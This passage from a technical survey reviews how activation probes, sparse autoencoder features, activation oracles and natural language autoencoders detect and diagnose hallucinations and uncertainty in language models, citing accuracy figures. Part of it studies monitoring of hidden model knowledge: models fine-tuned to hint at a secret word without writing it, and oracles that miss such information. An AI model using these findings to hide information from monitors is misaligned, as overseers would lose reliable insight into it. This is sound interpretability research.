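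*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports that, in tests on open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters, probes performed as well as methods that sample several answers, while using up to 100 times less computation. Collecting labels for a probe, then checking or refitting it whenever the model changes, will probably take more effort than running it.

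When a commercial model is offered only through an online service, an open-weight model can process the finished text instead, as in *Grounding Probes*. That system checks whether an answer agrees with the documents supplied to the model. One probe worked across six answer-writing models, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 depending on which model processed the text. This extra step took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor. A detector trained on text alone had an AUROC of 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's raised this to 0.924.

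Li and colleagues found only a very small gain from hidden states in their tests. This suggests that for open-ended answers, a detector built on token probabilities may be nearly as good where the service provides them. Access to activations is therefore useful but not essential for many applications.

### Are uncertainty probes in use?

Some companies run activation probes in products, but the published examples concern safety. According to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google added probes to production versions of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect misuse. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) names two other industrial systems that read activations, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Alibaba's Kelp, which both monitor for harmful content.

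SingProbe itself comes closer to an uncertainty monitor. At every token, it gives separate scores for the intent of the request, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination. Ant Group released versions for 29 open-weight models and built the probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. It reports that the probe adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving a model. An uncertainty probe is therefore practical to deploy, but the release is not evidence that any product uses one to warn people about factual errors.

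Other production tools don't use activations. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a hallucination detector that reads only text. A small classifier first decides whether a request needs fact-checking, so the system can skip the check for requests such as creative writing. Checking an answer against 4,000 tokens of source material takes about 125 milliseconds, comparable to the time for a separate reading model in *Grounding Probes*.

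There seems to be no published account of a deployed product that uses a model's activations to warn users that an answer may be false. Companies may do this without saying so, but outsiders then have no measurements of how often the warnings are right in ordinary use.

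## Can activations show what the model is confused about?

A probe reduces an activation to a single number, so very different problems can give the same score. Suppose a linear probe has weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a high score means a high risk of error. The activations $(5, 0)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(-3, 6)$ lie far apart, but each scores 3. An activation with 4,096 entries can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. The activation may well contain information about the cause of the problem that the score leaves out.

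Questions that confuse a model for different reasons might get the same risk score, even though they need different responses. "What sport does Michael Batkin play?" uses an invented name, so the model should decline to answer. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, so the model should ask which. "How tall is Mount Kilmnajaro?" contains a garbled word, and the model could probably answer if the spelling were corrected.

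### Where the signal is, and how the model errs

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens at which activations best predict errors. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", correctness depends on "Hartford" but not on "iconic". They used a second language model to find answer-bearing tokens like "Hartford", then trained linear probes there and at other positions. The table gives AUROCs for two of their four models. The last row uses output confidence, taken as the lowest score among the answer-bearing tokens.

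| What the detector reads | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Activation at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Activation at the end of "Hartford" | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Output confidence within "Hartford" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

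The signal is fairly strong just after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the answer. Reading the probe at the answer improves detection a lot for maths but only a little for Llama on trivia. It also requires the second model to find the phrase to check first. The experiment therefore shows where to read a probe, which is a slightly different problem from finding the mistake in a paragraph with twenty candidate phrases.

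Orgad and colleagues also asked whether activations indicate the kind of error. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Then they trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations of a single answer.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| The model declines at least half the time | 0.85 to 0.88 |
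| It answers correctly at least half the time | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| A correct and a wrong answer are about equally common | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| It gives more than ten different answers | 0.84 to 0.90 |

Knowing the pattern would help an operator decide whether to sample again, but probes have the most trouble with the two patterns that matter most for this decision, a repeated false answer and two competing answers. The three easier patterns are close to refusals, correct answers and a wide spread of answers, which other probes already detect. The poor result for repeated false answers fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes largely miss errors based on strong associations.

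The patterns describe what the model does, and the same pattern can have several causes. For example, a question about an obscure person and a request for a good novel could each produce more than ten different answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers used their error probe to choose among the 30 answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still write a wrong one. Some of the accuracy gain follows from the grouping, because choosing the most common answer always fails when more than half of the samples give the same wrong answer. The probe still needed some information about which answers were correct, though not about why the model preferred the wrong one.

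### Missing knowledge or many good continuations

A more informative diagnosis would separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next word is missing a fact, and its uncertainty is epistemic. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would have aleatoric uncertainty.

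Nobody has the true probabilities for ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They took tokens where LLaMA 7B's output entropy was 2 to 3 bits (2 bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens), then ran the same text through LLaMA 65B. They labelled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3 bits.

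A linear probe on the smaller model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93. The smaller model's entropy reached only 0.54, as expected when all the tokens have entropies in the same narrow range. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model could not have memorised it. The researchers also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, to stop the probe from learning, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop. Without retraining, the probe reached 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on computer code. A probe for Pythia-1.4B, with a 12-billion-parameter model as the larger model, fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

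The high scores depend on leaving out the middle cases. When the researchers included every token and split them at 1 bit of the larger model's entropy, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

A bigger problem for diagnosis is that the labels depend on what the larger model has learned. If neither model has learned an obscure fact, both are uncertain, and the method labels the uncertainty as aleatoric. The same would happen with Michael Batkin, since no model has any facts about him. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the larger model's knowledge add errors to the labels. Strictly speaking, the probe predicts whether a larger model would be confident, which is useful for deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model but less useful for deciding whether to decline to answer.

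The aleatoric group is also too broad to identify ambiguous questions. For example, "Vänern is" has many continuations but needs no clarification. The researchers mention that Hou and colleagues (2023) instead combined a model's answers to several clarified versions of a question. If a model consistently answers "Tbilisi" when the question specifies the country of Georgia and "Atlanta" when it specifies the state, the original question was ambiguous. If the answers still vary after clarification, the model probably lacks the fact. This method doesn't require activations, so a probe for ambiguity should either outperform it or do as well with less computation.

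### Features matched to particular mistakes

The features of a sparse autoencoder might give a more specific diagnosis, because many of them match recognisable concepts. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report features that match particular kinds of factual error in Gemma-2-9B. They scored each feature $i$ by how much it favours the wrong answer over the correct one:

$$C_i = s_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

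Here $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction in the activation, and $u$ is the vector the model uses to turn an activation into a score for a given token. The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest average scores in layers 23 to 35 and trained a logistic regression on them. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval, which supplied the training data, and 0.804 on TriviaQA. HaloScope, a detector that uses ordinary hidden states, reached 0.844 on HaluEval and 0.789 on TriviaQA.

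From the 50 highest-scoring features, the researchers then picked four that were strongly active almost only on false answers. The answers that activated one feature most strongly all gave the same wrong year, 1993. Another feature was active on answers with shifted numbers, such as dates four years too late. The third was active on confusions such as Tesla for Edison or Newton for Einstein, which the researchers call domain-specific. They call the fourth cross-domain, but their examples, Tolkien for Rowling and Jobs for Gates, also pair people from the same field, so the last two labels seem rather arbitrary.

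The 1993 feature may also be more related to the year than to making mistakes. Suppose it has a strength of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the vector for "1993" and 0.5 with the vector for "1987". If the correct answer is 1987 and the model writes 1993, the feature scores $2 \times (1.5 - 0.5) = 2$. If the correct answer is 1993 and the model writes 1987, it scores $-2$. A feature that only promotes "1993" would therefore look like a cause of error in a dataset where 1993 is usually the wrong answer.

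Researchers could settle this by checking the feature on questions whose correct answer is 1993, and by switching it off to see whether the errors disappear. The main experiments in *HalluSAE* include neither test, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling their method "causal". A hundred random features from the same layers reached 0.76 on HaluEval, so a method can score well there without finding what produced the errors. The evidence is stronger for the unknown-name features in Gemma 2, because when Ferrando and colleagues changed those features, the model's refusals changed too.

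### Asking a second model about the activations

A fixed set of features can only express what is in its dictionary. An activation oracle is meant to be more flexible. It is a language model that receives activations as well as text and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train a small set of added weights. They run the target model on a prompt, save its activations, and insert them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. If $r$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $h$ is the saved one, the result is

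$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The oracle rescales the saved activation $h$ to the length of $r$ before adding it, which preserves only the direction of $h$. If $r$ has length 2 and $h$ is $(30, 40)$, the oracle adds $(1.2, 1.6)$. A plain-text question follows, such as "Is this statement true?"

The training set has about a million examples, including questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the saved activations. An operator could then, in principle, ask the oracle what is unclear about a question.

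An oracle may simply reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for open-weight models gave the right country, food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. So the oracles obtain some information that is not in the prompt, but not reliably.

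Karvonen and colleagues tried detecting hallucinations only once, informally. They asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* in detail and found three errors among fourteen details. They gave the oracle activations from the answer and asked whether it was confident that the statement was accurate. The oracle flagged three details, two of which were wrong. Choosing three details at random would catch at least two of the errors about 9% of the time, so this is very weak evidence. Asking Qwen3-8B simple follow-up questions worked about as well. They also didn't ask the oracle what had caused the errors, so the test covered only detection.

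The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell which answers to trust. They used versions of a target model that had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle had to name the word from the activations. The table gives ranges over four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

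| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22 to 43% | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22 to 43% | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| The oracle's probability for each of 20 listed words | 53 to 65% | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The written confidence score was useless because the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time. Listing the possible words helped both accuracy and confidence, because the oracle often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password" when it answered in free text.

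By analogy, an operator might do better to list possible causes of confusion, such as an unknown name, an ambiguous question or a misspelling, and have the oracle score each one. Torrielli and colleagues did not test this. A list would exclude any cause that nobody had thought of. Fine-tuning a model to keep one secret word also probably leaves a much clearer trace than ordinary confusion.

Training an oracle on a particular model can also make it overlook information in that model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that each had one of five secret words. For the models most heavily trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model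 with the same secret. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse to discuss the secret.

A linear probe could still recover the word from inside the oracle, so the oracle had the information but left it out of its answer. The secret was present in every training example and probably irrelevant to most of the questions, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. An oracle could fail to report a model's constant confusion for the same reason, so a report of no problem is poor evidence that there isn't one.

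### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has a large set of activations labelled with what the model was confused about. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat{h}(z)$. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that keep the error $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$ small.

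The researchers report the share of the variance in the activations that the text preserves. For example, if the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 1 and the average reconstruction error is 0.25, that share is 0.75. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, because without this step the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The later training does not require the descriptions to be true.

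Even so, the method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The prompt's mention of vodka did not seem to explain this, because references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

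This example comes closer than almost any other to showing what a model was confused about. The description was specific, ruled out an obvious alternative and pointed to a cause that the researchers could check independently. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it. But these are selected case studies, so they can't show how often descriptions are this helpful.

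Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also contain invented details, which usually fit the general theme of the text. For a text about a historical dynasty, the NLA's description might include a king from that dynasty whom the text does not mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give less weight to single details.

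Invented details are very common in these descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. According to a language model judge, the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims. One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". A description of its activation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would correctly learn that the text concerns somebody's real name, but if the model was confused about the name itself, the description would be wrong about the detail the reader needed.

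A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, because a model might associate a passage with something the passage never mentions, as with the Russian speaker. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that implausible descriptions are unlikely to be true accounts of the computation, but could be. An operator still has no direct way to tell whether such a claim reflects an unexpected association or is made up.

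More of the usual training makes the descriptions more informative but less reliable. Lek and colleagues measured how specific the descriptions were using pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A reader who sees only the description must say who lent the book. Early in training, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the description of the other text. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. Meanwhile, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. The researchers propose a different reward, based on how well a description helps to remove noise from an activation. This reward slows the growth of unsupported claims but does not eliminate them.

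They also ran a test that comes close to diagnosing unclear or unanswerable questions. Another language model read only the descriptions and predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was between 0.83 and 0.84 for three of Anthropic's NLAs and 0.65 for the one trained on Llama-3.3-70B. This score measures how well the descriptions predict what the model will do, whether or not it should do it. If a model answers the question about Georgia without noticing the ambiguity, "answer" is the correct prediction. The same predictions might also be possible from the prompt alone, in which case the activations would add nothing.

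A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* discusses an earlier system by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner (2026) in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough reason to believe a description.

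### Asking the model itself

The simplest approach would be to ask the model what it finds confusing. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a related ability by adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. According to Karvonen and colleagues, models could sometimes report that someone was steering them and describe the concept.

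Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied the same ability in open-weight models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the planted concepts but named at most 13.9% of them. Both figures are maxima, so they may come from different settings. A probe can similarly give a warning without an explanation, but here the warning comes from the model itself.

It is unclear how well this applies to ordinary confusion. The experimenter knows exactly which concept was planted. But when a model can't answer a question about Michael Batkin, there may be no extra concept for it to name, because the problem is missing knowledge. A garbled word might weakly activate several concepts at once. A model could therefore become good at naming planted concepts and still be unable to say why a question is difficult.

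A model's report about itself also differs from an outside reading of its activations because the report is produced by the same network whose reliability is in doubt, and training affects how the model talks about itself. Gemma 2, for example, tended to claim that it knew unknown names. A probe on the activations does not depend on what the model has learned to write about itself, although probes have other weaknesses.

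### Does the diagnosis predict what will fix the error?

A good diagnosis of a model's confusion should predict which added information will remove the error. If a monitor attributes a wrong answer about Kilimanjaro to the garbled spelling, correcting the spelling should fix the answer, and explaining what "tall" means should not. We can run this test without knowing what the model was "really" confused about.

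Ahdritz and colleagues tried a simple version, which needs no training and no access to activations. For the text "Vänern is the largest lake in", they take one of the model's likely continuations, such as "Sweden", and build a new prompt:

1. The original text with "Sweden" added at the end.
2. A marker that separates two documents.
3. The original text again, for the model to continue.

They repeat this for each likely continuation and record the lowest output entropy. A model that lacks a fact should copy the hint and become more certain, while a model facing many good continuations should be less affected by it.

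For LLaMA 7B, this method predicted whether the uncertainty was epistemic or aleatoric with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, again with a larger model as the stand-in. Entropy without hints reached 0.52 to 0.56. The method's AUROC was 0.61 for LLaMA 30B and only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models. Removing the separator between the two documents lowered the 7B result to 0.56. The response to a hint therefore contains some information about the kind of uncertainty, but the method is sensitive to the choice of model and the prompt format.

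A model can also change its answer to match a wrong hint. The researchers trained a small model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and some with a random one. On questions with a fixed answer, the model gave the answer in the hint whether or not that answer was right. A proper test must therefore add true information and check that the new answer is correct.

The information also has to address only one suspected cause. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers. Such passages would fix many errors whatever their cause, so the gain in accuracy does not support any particular diagnosis.

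Suppose a set of errors has three possible causes, each with a matching remedy. For an obscure name, the remedy is a short description of the person; for an ambiguous question, a note saying which meaning the user intended; and for a misspelling, the correct spelling. If the matching remedy fixes 60% of errors and each of the other two fixes 5%, choosing a remedy at random would fix about 23%. Using a diagnosis that leads to the matching remedy 80% of the time, and to one of the other two the rest of the time, would fix $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 5 = 49\%$.

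Random choice is too easy a comparison, though. A language model that reads only the question could probably spot the misspelled "Kilmnajaro" and the ambiguous "Georgia". Applying all three remedies at once might fix more errors than choosing one based on a diagnosis, but it would require a search and an extra question to the user each time. Activations would be most useful when the text doesn't reveal the cause, such as when one model has learned about a real name and another hasn't.

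Lek and colleagues mention a benchmark called CHIVE that makes a similar comparison for behaviour in general. It tests whether NLAs and other tools improve predictions of how a model's behaviour would change under altered conditions, compared with predictions made from the original text alone. A version for factual errors would use the remedies as the altered conditions and count how often the predicted remedy produces a correct answer.
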